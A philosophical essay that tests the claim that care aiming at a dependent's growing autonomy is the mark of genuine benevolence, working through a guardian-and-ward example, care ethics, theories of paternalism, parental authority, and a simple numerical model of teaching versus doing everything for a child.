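# Autonomy-promoting care as the mark of genuine benevolence toward dependents

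## The claim and the words it uses

Autonomy-promoting care aims to increase a person's ability to direct their own life, and gives up control as that ability grows. Many writers on parenting, teaching and aid take it as the mark of genuine benevolence. They hold that someone who really cares for a person in their charge wants that person to grow and, in time, to need less looking after. Mayeroff (1971), in *On Caring*, described caring for another person, in the most significant sense, as helping him grow, and warned against confusing this with comforting or maintaining him. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis (1963), in *The Four Loves*, held that we feed children so that they may soon feed themselves, and that a love which gives must work "towards its own abdication". The argument behind the claim is that a person's good includes being able to direct their own life, so anyone who wants that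 person's good must want this ability to grow.

A guardian has looked after his ward since she was small. He keeps her safe, feeds her well and makes sure she has company and things to enjoy. She is content and says so. He has never taught her to read or manage money, though she could learn both, so he reads her letters to her and pays her bills. He isn't stealing from her. What, if anything, is missing from his care?

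The most obvious complaint is that he has left her exposed, because she can't look after herself if he falls ill or turns out to be less honest than he seems. That is fair, but it is a complaint about risk, and a good enough insurance policy would resolve it. The question is more interesting if nothing will ever go wrong, so suppose he has lined up a successor who is just as kind and competent, and a third after that. Mayeroff's distinction still applies to him, because he comforts and maintains her but doesn't help her grow.

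### The guardian's motives

The ward is a dependent, someone whose life goes well only if a more capable party provides for or protects them. The guardian is her carer, the more capable party who looks after her. A carer can be a person, an institution or a machine. The guardian is benevolent if he wants what is good for the ward for her own sake.

Wanting someone's good "for her own sake" is harder than it looks. LitCharts' *Charity Quotes in The Four Loves* quotes Lewis distinguishing the wish for someone's good from any source from the wish for only the good one can give her oneself. He adds that a carer with a ravenous need to be needed will keep people needy or invent needs for them. This suggests a test, such as how a guardian reacts when an aunt offers to teach his ward to read. If he wants the ward's good wherever it comes from, he has no reason to mind that the aunt will provide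 it. If he minds because his evenings of reading aloud to her would end, he also wanted something besides her good, perhaps without noticing.

The guardian may be paternalistic, but that description is incomplete. Paternalism means overriding or bypassing someone's choice for their own good. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, says it is controversial because it combines a benevolent end with coercive means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: an act or omission interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the agent goes ahead without that person's consent, and he does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. The guardian's failure to teach might meet all three. Withholding information that a person has a right to have counts as interference, and the ward can hardly have consented to an omission she doesn't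 know about.

The last condition depends on his reasons, though. He is a paternalist if he thinks bank statements would only worry her, but not if it has never occurred to him to teach her. She is equally illiterate in both cases, and his care lacks the same thing, so the fault can't be paternalism.

A carer who promotes someone's autonomy can still be paternalistic. If a ward finds lessons dull and doesn't want them, a guardian who makes her take them purely for her own good meets the same conditions for paternalism. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's own examples is a philosophy department that requires a student to take logic. Some people defend paternalism on the ground that restricting a person's autonomy for a while can advance it in the long run. According to the encyclopedia, Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism when the person is a child,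 and on the paternalist when the person is an adult of sound mind. So compulsory lessons are easy to defend when the ward is seven and much harder to defend when she is thirty.

### What care can aim at

Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in *The Social Science of Caregiving*, ask what unites the care of infants, the ill, the old and even the dead. They find that care is asymmetric, because the carer has resources that the other person lacks, and altruistic, because the carer gives those resources in response to that lack and regardless of return. Care therefore differs from a contract, which two autonomous parties of equal standing enter for what each gets out of it. It also differs from a power relationship, which is asymmetric too, but in which the weaker side ends up serving the interests of the stronger. The guardian easily meets both conditions, since he gives the ward what she lacks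 and asks for nothing in return.

Gopnik and colleagues distinguish three aims a carer may have. The first is the dependent's objective good, as when someone feeds a baby or gives an old man his medicine. The second is what the dependent wants, which can conflict with his good, as when an elderly father insists on eating food that is bad for him or on staying in a house that may no longer be safe. The third is the dependent's autonomy, which the carer promotes by giving her enough resources to pursue her own goals instead of fulfilling any particular goal for her. They find this third aim most vivid in the care of adolescents and ill people, and think it may also guide a richer community that wants to help a poorer one.

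The guardian does well whether we judge him by the ward's safety, food and health or by what she wants, since she is content. But she formed her wants in a house where only he handles letters and money. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, observes that part of a teacher's or therapist's job is to help someone form autonomous desires, which may be very different from the teacher's own. The guardian has satisfied the ward's desires without giving her much chance to form others, so her contentment is weaker evidence in his favour than it first appears.

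Gopnik and colleagues introduce the third aim as one form of care beside two others, which suggests that a carer may do without it. At the end of the same essay, they say that all successful care shares a commitment to the autonomy and well-being of the cared-for. The two statements are consistent if care without any regard for autonomy is still care, but not successful care. That seems a reasonable description of the guardian, but it is much milder than saying that he isn't genuinely benevolent, which they don't argue for in the essay.

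### Four things that growth toward independence can mean

Lewis and Mayeroff want different things for the recipient, though their views look similar. Lewis wants the recipient to reach a state where he no longer needs the gift. For Mayeroff, a person grows by becoming more self-determining, which means choosing values grounded in his own experience, making his own decisions and taking responsibility for them. Someone can do all of that and still need a great deal of help. "Growth toward independence" covers at least four conditions, and a person can have any one of them while lacking another.

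**Managing without help** is independence in the strict sense. The ward would have it if she could read her own letters and pay her own bills without the carer's help.

**Directing one's own life.** Autonomy is directing one's own life by one's own judgement, and it is compatible with receiving help. A wheelchair user who relies on an assistant to get out of bed, wash and cook is not independent, but she may be entirely autonomous. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 5* (2017) says that the disabled person should control the funding, recruit, train and supervise the assistant, and decide who helps her, how, when and where. The Committee calls this "independent living", by which it means choice and control, or autonomy. It warns against reading the phrase solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself.

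The guardian therefore has a second way to improve his care, which doesn't require teaching the ward to read. He could read every letter aloud, explain what each bill is for, and then do as she decides. She would need him as much as before, but she would be running her own life. Conversely, a young man may cook, earn a wage and keep his accounts in order, and still take whatever job his father picks because he has never learned to ask what he wants.

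Whether the ward is already autonomous depends on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sets out several rival accounts of what it takes to govern oneself. On a strictly coherentist account, a person governs herself when her motives agree with her own point of view on what she does, however she came by that point of view. Even an addict qualifies if he has no objection to his addiction. The ward approves of her life, so she qualifies too, and the guardian has taken no autonomy from her. Other accounts require that a person be able to respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does, or to evaluate and revise her own motives. The ward does worse on these, since she can't weigh choices about her money that she doesn't know she has. Anyone who thinks the guardian has stunted her autonomy needs an account of this more demanding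 kind, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

**Being free of domination** means not being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not the other uses it. The idea comes from republican political theory. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard illustration, a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. They are still slaves, because he could interfere whenever he chose.

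Suppose the guardian relents and teaches the ward everything. She runs her own household well for ten years, but the law still lets him take back her money and her front-door key whenever he likes. She has independence and directs her own life from day to day, but he still dominates her. Or suppose he teaches her nothing, but a court inspects his accounts every year, hears her complaints and can remove him. He then dominates her much less, though she reads no better than before. Republicans advise reducing the master's domination, not merely making him kinder, either by curbing his power, as the court does, or by making his subjects less dependent on him, as reading lessons do.

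Republican theorists make a similar point about families. Children's rights reduced parents' arbitrary power without making small children any better at fending for themselves. Some arbitrary power probably has to remain for family life to survive, which is one reason to weigh freedom from domination against other goods rather than require every decent carer to provide it in full.

**Reaching parity** means coming to have abilities roughly equal to the carer's. A piano pupil who can learn any new piece alone no longer needs her teacher, even if she never plays half as well as he does. The ward needs enough arithmetic to run a household, but not the guardian's skill with investments. Equals can also depend on each other completely, as when a surgeon with appendicitis needs a colleague who is no better a surgeon than she is. Neither Lewis's formula nor Mayeroff's requires parity, though it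 is easy to start requiring it by mistake when using the word "independence".

### Three readings of "mark"

Calling autonomy-promoting care the mark of benevolence may mean that nobody is benevolent without it, that anyone who provides it is benevolent, or only that it is evidence of benevolence.

As it stands, the claim is too strong if read as a necessary condition. It would mean that the guardian isn't benevolent, however fond he is of the ward, because he doesn't aim at her growth. But suppose a doctor once told him, wrongly, that she could never learn to read. He then wants her good as much as anyone could, but is mistaken about a fact. Some dependents also have no prospect of growth. Gopnik counts a husband's care for a wife with Alzheimer's disease among the most vivid examples of love, and nobody would stop calling him benevolent because she will not recover.

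A defender can narrow the condition to carers who know that the dependent could grow and that growing would do her no harm. The guardian in the original case may well be such a carer. But on Suber's description of paternalism, a person can have a benevolent end and still choose for someone else, so a guardian who thinks a sheltered life is best for his ward has a benevolent end. The defender has to reply that he is wrong about what her good consists in, and explain why this mistake makes him less than benevolent rather than benevolent but misguided.

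The claim is less plausible as a sufficient condition. A guardian may teach his ward arithmetic because he wants an unpaid bookkeeper, or bring her up to full independence as fast as he can because he is tired of paying for her keep. He increases her ability to direct her own life, and may even give up control over it, but he does so for his own sake. One could reply that this isn't autonomy-promoting *care*, since care is altruistic by nature. That saves the claim but makes it nearly empty, because an observer would have to know that the guardian was acting for the ward's sake before recognising the mark.

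The evidential reading is a weaker claim. A guardian who teaches his ward gives something up, if only her company and his place in the house, so he is more likely to do it if he cares about her. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often benevolent guardians teach their wards than self-serving ones do. Say that eight in ten benevolent guardians would teach the ward, and two in ten self-serving guardians would. Learning that a guardian teaches her then multiplies the odds that he is benevolent by four, and learning that he doesn't divides them by four. But if eight in ten self-serving guardians would also teach her, because they all want bookkeepers, an observer learns nothing about his motives from the lessons. The mark is therefore the strongest evidence when the carer stands to lose a lot from the dependent's growth, and it can mislead badly when the carer stands to gain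 from it.

People now ask the question about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, because humanity might depend on such a system as the ward depends on her guardian. Gopnik and colleagues note that it has become more pressing to think about artificial agents as potential carers as AI takes a more central role in people's lives. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed building superintelligent systems to care for people as a mother cares for her child. If such a system kept everyone safe, fed and content, people would need to know whether that was enough to call it benevolent.

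## Why wanting someone's good could mean wanting their growth

The argument that benevolence leads to autonomy-promoting care can be set out in four numbered steps, two premises followed by two conclusions.

1. Benevolence is wanting another person's good for that person's own sake.
2. The good of a dependent who can grow includes coming to direct their own life.
3. So a benevolent carer who can promote that growth at acceptable cost will do so, and will accept losing control.
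4. A carer who withholds available growth therefore lacks benevolence or misunderstands the dependent's good.

The guardian who never taught his ward to read seems to fall under premise 4. But the case of the guardian misled by a doctor showed that premise 3 can be true only of carers who know what the dependent can do. They must also agree that growing would be good for her. The second half of premise 4 allows for carers who fail either condition, since they may be benevolent but mistaken.

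### What it means to want someone's good

Premise 1 depends heavily on what "good" means. If the ward's good were simply whatever she wants, the guardian would have nothing left to do, because the ward already has everything she wants. The philosopher Darwall rejects that view in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On his account, what is good for someone is what one ought to want for her insofar as one cares for her.

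One of his reasons comes from people who care little for themselves. A deeply depressed man may prefer to stay in bed. Even if he grants that an evening with friends would be better for him, he may see no reason to go, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. What he prefers is then different from what is good for him, and a friend who cares about him can see this when he can't. Self-sacrifice is another reason. If a person's good were the same as whatever she valued, nobody could knowingly give up some of her own good for something she valued more.

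Darwall also distinguishes wanting someone's good from wanting it for her sake. A man could come to want a woman's good through habit and association, as some people come to want money for itself, without caring about her at all. If she then fell ill, he would be frustrated, as he would be by any unsatisfied desire, whereas someone who cared about her would be sad on her behalf.

This account may seem circular, because caring about someone seems to mean wanting what is good for her. Darwall replies that care is a real psychological state, which he calls sympathetic concern, and that we can recognise it without defining it. We explain a man's wish for his sister's good by saying that he cares about her, and we never explain his caring by that wish. Rosati finds the theory rich and appealing but argues that it isn't an analysis of welfare. Whoever is right, Premise 1 requires only that someone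 who cares about the ward should want what is good for her, and that this can differ from what she asks for.

The word "ought" in the account affects the later steps, though. Darwall compares the link between care and welfare to the rule that anyone who adopts an end must either take the necessary means or give up the end. A man who wants to learn Spanish but never opens the textbook may still want to learn it, but he fails to meet a standard he took on by adopting that end. Similarly, a guardian may care about his ward and yet fail to do what his care requires, perhaps because he is lazy or afraid of change. So premise 3 should be about what a benevolent carer has reason to do, since it is too strong as a prediction of what he will do.

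### Why growth might belong to a person's good

None of this shows that the ward's good includes running her own life. Mayeroff comes close to making that true by definition, because he takes caring to be helping the other grow. A carer in his sense lets the direction of the other's growth guide what he does and doesn't impose his own. He keeps checking whether his actions further that growth, and changes them if they don't. If the other person basically doesn't grow, he isn't caring. A parent who would rather have a child stay dependent than become self-determining "does not care", however much he provides.

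The guardian clearly fails this test, but Mayeroff is describing one meaning of "caring", which he separates from wishing someone well. A critic can agree that the guardian doesn't care in this sense and insist that he wishes the ward well for her own sake, which is all premise 1 requires. The test is also too strict in demanding results. It implies that a teacher who patiently helps a slow pupil for years never cared about him if the pupil learns nothing.

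The American philosopher John Dewey gives a reason for premise 2. *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman, 2025), which holds that much help overrides or undercuts people's capacity to help themselves, quotes Dewey's attack on attempts to "make others happy". Dewey thought that we harm others and indulge ourselves unless we do this by "liberating their powers" and engaging them in activities that enlarge the meaning of life. He held that a person's good lies in activity that keeps growing in meaning, and that this good is the same kind of thing in other people as in oneself. On this view, nobody can simply give another person happiness. A helper can only widen the other person's horizon and give her command of her own powers, so that she can find happiness in her own way.

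This appeal to consistency is fairly persuasive. If the guardian wouldn't give up managing his own affairs in return for a comfortable room and a steady supply of treats, he should ask why he thinks that arrangement is enough for her. But Dewey overstates the point when he says "harm". Someone who takes soup to a neighbour with flu does her no harm, even though he liberates none of her powers. The argument still supports the more modest view that comfort and pleasure aren't enough for someone who is capable of more.

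Ellerman also quotes John Stuart Mill's test for all plans of philanthropy. Help should give a person a better chance of succeeding by her own "labour, skill, and prudence", and should not make self-help unnecessary by replacing them. The guardian fails the test when he pays the ward's bills for her, and would pass it if he taught her arithmetic. But the test measures independence rather than autonomy. A barrister whose clerk keeps her diary relies on his labour and prudence instead of her own, yet she is no worse off, because she could keep the diary herself and decided not to. Mill's test is most useful for ruling out help that replaces a skill before the person has had a chance to learn it.

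Immanuel Kant goes further than either of them. In the passage that Ellerman quotes, he imagines a government founded on benevolence toward the people, like a father's toward his children. Its subjects would be like minors who can't tell what is good for them, and would have to wait for the head of state to judge what should make them happy. Kant calls this "the worst conceivable despotism". He objects to how the ruler treats people who are entitled to judge for themselves, but he never accuses the ruler of lacking benevolence. His remark is therefore better evidence that benevolence isn't enough than that a controlling carer has none.

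### Whether benevolence or respect requires a carer to give up control

Darwall's distinction between care and respect helps to explain Kant's complaint. On his account, to care for someone is to be guided by her welfare, while to respect her is to be guided by her dignity, which includes giving weight to what she herself considers good. If a toddler refuses his broccoli, his refusal may matter to his parents only as a sign that eating it would upset him. Once he is a competent adult, his will counts in its own right, and a parent who still considers only his welfare is paternalistic in the pejorative sense.

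This is a problem for the last part of premise 3. Perhaps the guardian should give an adult ward control of her own bank account because he owes it to her out of respect, whether or not it is good for her. If so, he could refuse and still be entirely benevolent.

A defender can answer that respect for someone's mature judgement doesn't explain why anyone should help her acquire it. A small child has no such judgement yet, so her parents' reason for developing it is more plausibly that they want her to have a good life. Mayeroff observes that a child grows partly by making decisions that match his powers and experience, so a carer who wants this growth has to give up some control to bring it about.

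That answer doesn't cover all the control a carer might have. A guardian might keep, but never use, a legal power over the money of a ward who is fully taught. This doesn't stunt her growth, which is already complete. Benevolence gives him some reason to give up the power if it worries her, but if she doesn't know about it, his reason has to come mostly from respect. So premise 3 holds for the control a carer must give up for the dependent to grow, and is doubtful for the rest.

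### What a carer gains from dependence

Another argument for premise 4 doesn't rely on any particular theory of a person's good. Keeping someone dependent often benefits the carer, who may get money, obedience, or just the pleasure of being needed. If a dependent could grow safely and with little effort or expense, but her carer prevents it, his self-interest is an obvious explanation.

The Chicago reformer Jane Addams described such a case in "A Modern Lear", a speech she first gave in March 1896, according to Library of America (2022). The railway carriage manufacturer George Pullman had built a model town for his workers, with sanitary houses, parks and a theatre. According to Milestone Documents' *Jane Addams*, three thousand of them went on strike in May 1894 against a 25 per cent wage cut. Many people thought the strikers ungrateful. Addams compared Pullman to Shakespeare's King Lear,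 who offers his daughters shares of his kingdom in return for declaring their love, and disowns Cordelia when she won't flatter him.

Addams imagines Lear dangling a bauble before the infant Cordelia for the pleasure of seeing her reach for it, and later enjoying her delight in the jewels he gave her. He expects the same response when he gives away a kingdom. Instead he finds that she has a character of her own and acts on a principle that did not come from him. Addams thinks many parents eventually face this test of keeping the relationship tender once the child is an adult.

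Addams grants that Pullman probably began from an honest wish to give his workers the best surroundings. But he assumed that he knew what they needed, and denied them the right to organise, which might have let them tell him. His company required a return of at least 4 per cent on its investment in the town, so it didn't lower rents when it lowered wages. As Addams tells it, he gradually came to care about the town most when it made him feel benevolent, and stopped measuring it by what the men needed, and gratitude to him replaced responsibility to one another. Dewey called the essay one of the greatest things he had ever read, and Ellerman traces Dewey's criticism of paternalism partly to it.

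The strike is weak evidence that people resent being looked after. Workers whose pay falls while their rent stays the same would be angry even with a landlord who consulted them about everything. Addams also had to guess at Pullman's thoughts from his conduct. Her comparison is more useful as an account of how a carer's motives can change without his noticing. She doesn't claim that Pullman was a hypocrite from the start.

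If that can happen, the two alternatives in premise 4 are harder to separate than they look. The guardian enjoys his evenings of reading aloud, and he may sincerely come to believe that learning to read would be a strain for the ward. He misunderstands her good because the misunderstanding suits him. Mayeroff says the same of the overprotective father, who responds more to his own needs than to his child's, whatever he may think he is doing. A carer's reaction to growth is more telling than anything he says about his motives. Mayeroff describes one mother who hugs her child with joy when he begins to do things for himself, and another person who resents the same growth, as if the child had overstepped.

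### The contented dependent

The obvious defense of the guardian is that the ward is happy. She doesn't miss reading, and nobody has taken away anything she wanted. If so, premise 2 is false of her, because she would gain nothing from directing her own life.

The reply assumes that a life is good for someone if she thinks it is, or if it satisfies her desires. Darwall makes this hard to believe with the case of a novelist who is delighted because he thinks his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. People can reasonably disagree about whether this illusion does him any good, even though his satisfaction isn't in doubt. *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006) endorses the general point that a good life isn't necessarily one that its owner thinks good, or one that satisfies her desires. Another complication is that people often lower their desires to fit what they can get.

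This shows only that the ward could be missing something. One way to test whether she is missing the chance to direct her own life is to consider a choice between two futures for a newborn girl you care about. She will be equally content and safe in both. In one, somebody else will always handle her letters and money, and in the other she will learn to handle them herself and decide what to do with her life. Most people would choose the second without much hesitation, which by Darwall's account is some evidence that it is better for her.

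It is less clear why they would choose it. A woman who can read has novels, a wider choice of work, and friends in other towns to write to. If the ward could get all of these through her guardian, the second future would still be attractive, but the preference for it would be weaker, and a reader who thinks that only pleasure is good for people might not prefer it at all. Darwall's view of the best life doesn't settle the matter. He thinks a person benefits most from activities in which she appreciates things of real worth, such as beautiful music or other people, and the ward could do much of that while depending on her guardian.

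A gentler version of premise 2 is easier to defend. In *Restoring autonomy. Symmetry and asymmetry in care relationships*, the theologian De Lange agrees that care should aim at autonomy, but by autonomy he means the capability to develop one's uniqueness over a lifetime, not the freedom of an independent rational individual. He thinks the inequality between carer and recipient is essential at first but should be temporary. In his example, Jacopo Bassano's painting of the Good Samaritan, bending down to the wounded man is only the first part of the help; the Samaritan also gets underneath the man's body and tries to lift him.

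On this version, the ward can live well without doing her own accounts, as long as she has some chance to find out what she is like and what she wants. Her life in the guardian's house gives her little chance to do that.

### Growth as one good among several

Growth may be good for the ward, but so are safety and peace of mind. If every lesson about money sends her into a week of panic, or a dishonest cousin is waiting for the day she controls her own account, a guardian who puts off the lessons may be weighing her good sensibly.

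The words "at acceptable cost" in premise 3 allow for this, but they don't make clear whose costs count. A benevolent guardian has to count costs to the ward, because they affect her good. He may also count some costs to himself, since benevolence doesn't require a man with two jobs to stay up every night giving lessons. But he can't count his own loss of control as such a cost, because then any domineering guardian could call it unacceptable, and premise 3 would exclude nobody. Losing control counts only when his control protects the ward, and then it counts as a cost to her safety.

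A sheltered life isn't always safer, either. A woman who can read a contract is harder to cheat. Lessons that distress her for a few months may be worth it if they let her run her own affairs for decades, although a carer can easily use this argument to excuse too much pressure. Mayeroff suggests a reasonable limit. With a young child, the carer sometimes has to make important decisions and see them carried out, if only for the child's physical safety, and he should explain his reasons where he can. With an adult, he offers information and alternatives, points out the likely consequences, and leaves the decision to her.

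The guardian of an adult ward should offer lessons and explain what they would make possible. If the ward understands this and still refuses, she is directing her own life, and the guardian can't override her in the name of her autonomy. Premise 3 therefore gives growth some weight in a carer's decisions, but not priority over everything else.

### Carers who disagree

The guardian may consider all of this and still believe that a sheltered life is best for his ward. The aunt who wants to teach her to read may disagree with him even if they agree on every fact about her abilities and moods. Darwall holds that such disagreements are coherent, because a claim about someone's good is a claim about what a caring person should want for her, and the ordinary facts don't settle that.

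Premise 4 describes the guardian's position as a misunderstanding, but that is correct only if premise 2 is true. He rejects premise 2, so the aunt can't use premise 4 to prove him wrong. He might also be right about this particular ward.

The aunt can reasonably ask the guardian how he reached his view. Mayeroff says that good intentions don't guarantee a proper response to another person's needs. A carer has to know the ward's powers and limitations and be ready to learn more about her. If the guardian tried a few lessons, watched how the ward took to them and asked her what she thought, his disagreement is honest. His disagreement is much less impressive if he never considered the question, or if he would change his mind as soon as someone else offered to keep him company in the evenings. Premise 4 has to allow that an honest carer who has looked into the matter and reached a different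 answer is still benevolent.

### The care ethicist's complaint

Some philosophers of care would object to deriving what a carer should do from general premises. In *Caring*, Noddings (1984) bases ethics on the relation between the person who cares and the person cared for. She rejects principles as the main guide to conduct because, she argues, every principle implies exceptions and people who are proud of their principles treat others worse. Her ethic is rooted in receptivity, relatedness and responsiveness. She also holds that caring must be completed in the person cared for, so what the carer feels and does isn't enough.

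On this view, the guardian should begin with this particular woman and how she receives what he does. If she takes the reading lessons as a sign that he wants to be rid of her, something has gone wrong even if she learns to read. The argument can also seem to treat a relationship as a success when it is no longer necessary. Noddings thinks that people long to be in caring relations and that this longing moves them to be moral.

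The last worry is the easiest to answer, because premise 3 is about giving up control, and a carer can do that without leaving. Mayeroff notes that psychotherapy ends when the patient can take responsibility for his own life, but that parents help a child to look after himself without meaning to end the relationship. Responsiveness is also compatible with growth. Noddings herself mentions the hand that steadied us when we learned to ride a bicycle, and that help left us able to ride.

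Her view also has difficulty with the case of the guardian. He is warm and attentive, and the ward responds with affection. If he only has to respond to the needs she expresses, he is doing well. But if a good carer should also notice a need she has never felt, such as the need to read, he must have some idea of what a person like her needs, which premise 2 is meant to supply.

Noddings does put one kind of growth at the centre, which is growth in the ability to care for others. She says the primary aim of all education is to nurture each person's ideal of herself as someone who cares. Mayeroff likewise says that helping another person grow means at least helping him to care for something or someone apart from himself. The ward has spent her life receiving care, and the guardian has given her few chances to look after anybody. That may be as large a gap in her life as her inability to read,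 and the phrase "directing her own life" in premise 2 doesn't really capture it.

### The argument in its weaker form

Premise 1 comes through these objections, provided that a person's good can differ from what she wants. The others need rewording:

- **Premise 2:** for a dependent who can grow, coming to direct their own life is normally one part of their good, alongside safety, happiness and the chance to care for others.
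- **Premise 3:** a benevolent carer who recognises this has reason to promote that growth when the costs allow, and to give up as much control as it requires. The reason to give up the remaining control comes largely from respect.
- **Premise 4:** a carer who withholds available growth needs a good explanation. He may lack benevolence or be mistaken, but he may also be protecting the dependent from something worse, be unable to afford the help, or honestly disagree about what is good for them.

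The guardian in the original story has no such explanation, since the ward could learn to read and it would take him little effort to teach her. But the weaker argument doesn't prove that he lacks benevolence, because he may love her and never have thought about what else she could do.

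## Parents and children

Almost every child can grow up, so the argument should be strongest for children. Gopnik describes the morality of being a parent as taking a creature who can't make her own decisions and turning her into one who can. This takes unusually long in humans. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by age seven, whereas people in forager cultures don't support themselves until they are at least fifteen. Parents therefore have great power over their children for many years, and the best-known modern defences of that power treat it as temporary.

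### Why parental authority is temporary

In chapter 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argues against Robert Filmer, who had derived the authority of kings from that of fathers. If fathers ruled their children for life, kings could claim to rule their subjects in the same way. Locke accepts that parents have authority over small children, but he compares it to swaddling clothes. It supports the child while he is weak, then loosens as he grows older and learns to reason, until it drops off.

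Locke argues that nobody can be free under a law he can't understand. An adult is free because he can use his reason to learn the rules he lives under and run his affairs within them. A child can't do that yet, so turning him loose would abandon him rather than free him, and somebody has to decide for him in the meantime. Locke thinks parents have this power only because they have a duty to look after the child and inform his mind, "till reason shall take its place and ease them of that trouble". A father who abandons his child loses the power, and a foster-father who brings the child up acquires it. Once the son can reason for himself, which English law presumed at twenty-one, he is as free as his father.

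On this account, the guardian can't keep his authority on the ground that his ward is unable to manage her own affairs if he has left her uneducated, because his authority comes from a duty to educate her. But Locke thinks the son is entitled to freedom even if his father would run his life more skilfully, and he doesn't defend this freedom by saying that it will make the son's life go better. Locke also holds that grown children owe their parents honour and support for life, though not obedience, so he doesn't expect the relationship to end when the parents' authority does.

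The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), asks how a child can have rights that she is too young to exercise. He answers that adults hold some rights in trust for her until she grows up. A two-month-old baby can't walk down a public pavement, but cutting off his legs would already violate his right to do so later. The guardian did something similar but milder when he never taught his ward to read. He closed off most kinds of work and study years before she could have chosen any of them.

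Feinberg applies the child's right to an open future to parents who want to limit their children's schooling for religious reasons, such as the Amish families whom the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972 to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He wants education to send a child into adult life with as many opportunities open as possible. No parent can literally do this. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably never be a gymnast, and one who tries a new hobby every month may never be good at any of them. The right is more plausible if it requires parents to leave a child a decent range of lives to choose from and the ability to choose.

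In "What Is a Child?" (1999), Tamar Schapiro asks for more than keeping a child's options open. Following Kant, she argues that a child lacks not only knowledge and experience but also a settled point of view from which to decide between her own impulses. A four-year-old may want to be kind to her brother and also want all the blocks, and whichever wish is stronger tends to win. Schapiro compares her to the people Kant describes living without a state, who need a common authority to settle their disputes but have to act before they have one. Children work on this problem partly by playing. A girl who pretends to be a doctor in the morning and a pirate in the afternoon is trying out characters she might have.

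Adults must not obstruct this work, and Schapiro thinks they also owe children help in growing out of childhood. On her view, a guardian could leave a child plenty of options and still wrong the child by never letting them practise making decisions.

All three philosophers appeal to what a child is owed as a future adult. In Darwall's terms, these are mostly reasons of respect, so they don't show that a father who won't give up control of his grown son's life lacks benevolence. That would require showing that the son would be better off running his own life.

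### Safety, growth and fitting in

The philosopher Sara Ruddick began with the work that mothers do, not with children's rights. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989), she counts as a mother anyone, man or woman, who takes on caring for children as a regular part of their working life. A mother has to keep the child safe, foster the child's growth, and raise a child whom the people around them will accept. Ruddick calls these demands preservation, growth and social acceptability.

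A parent's aims for a child can conflict within seconds. Ruddick imagines a mother watching her child push a friend aside to climb a tree. The mother wants to keep the child from falling, encourage the child's strength and courage, and teach the child not to shove people. If she calls the child down, the child is safer and learns better manners but loses some courage. If she says nothing, the child learns to climb but also learns that shoving works.

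Ruddick treats keeping a child alive as the aim that no mother can drop, so growth does not automatically take priority. This fits the weaker version of premise 2. A mother who forbids her child to climb one tree because its branches are rotten shows no lack of love. A mother who has forbidden every tree for ten years is much harder to defend, so an observer should judge her benevolence by what she does over time.

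Social acceptability differs from the other two demands because it comes from other people and may do the child no good. For example, a shy boy's grandparents may want him to sing for their guests. He does need some manners, since a child nobody can stand will have a hard life. But Ruddick warns that mothers may be tempted to defer to whoever is watching instead of using their own judgement. The demand can also favour growth, as when the neighbours expect a nine-year-old to walk to school alone and his mother would rather drive him.

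### Preparing a child for life without the parent

Ruddick doesn't say how much safety or comfort a parent should trade for growth. The cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner has tried to state the carer's goal more precisely. In *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025), he observes that in existing models of helping, the carer maximises what the learner gets now. He thinks such a carer could undermine the learner's autonomy.

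His alternative has two phases. In the developmental phase the carer and the learner interact, and in the autonomous phase the carer has gone and the learner has to act alone. During the developmental phase, an effective carer chooses the way of acting, π, that maximises the learner's expected utility in the autonomous phase, E[U | π]. U is a number for how well things go for the learner after the carer has left, and expected utility is the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

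This explains why parents often create chances for a child to learn when they could simply give her what she wants, and why some manageable risk may prepare her better than complete protection. The best policy is generally too hard to compute, so Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, has carers pursue growing autonomy instead, by shaping the child's surroundings, reducing risks and letting her explore safely. He also suggests borrowing approximations from machine learning, including methods that maximise empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future situation.

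A toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose a daughter will live with her father for ten more years and then alone for N years. Each year is scored by how well her practical affairs go, and both periods count, which is fairer to the father. If he does everything for her, each year at home scores 1, but she leaves with a skill of 0.2, so each year alone scores 0.2. If he teaches her, she burns dinners and loses her bus money, so each year at home scores only 0.5, but she leaves with a skill of 0.9, and each year alone scores 0.9. Doing everything gives a total of 10 + 0.2N, and teaching gives 5 + 0.9N.

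| Years alone (N) | Doing everything | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 7 | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 14 | 23 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 |

Teaching loses 5 points at home and gains 0.7 points for each year the child is alone, so the total gain exceeds the loss from N = 8 years. Most people outlive their parents by much more than that, so an ordinary father should teach.

If the father never leaves, N is 0, and doing everything for her scores 10 while teaching her scores 5. More years together don't change this. If he spends ten years teaching her to cook and then does everything for her forever, she never needs the skill and stays 5 points behind where she would have been had he done everything from the start. In this example, the case for growth depends entirely on the carer leaving.

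Kleiman-Weiner's own objective supports the same conclusion, although it leaves out the score at home and counts only the score once the daughter is alone. Teaching is the better policy if she spends even one year alone, since 0.9 is more than 0.2. If she spends none, the objective has nothing to maximise and gives her father no reason to prefer either policy.

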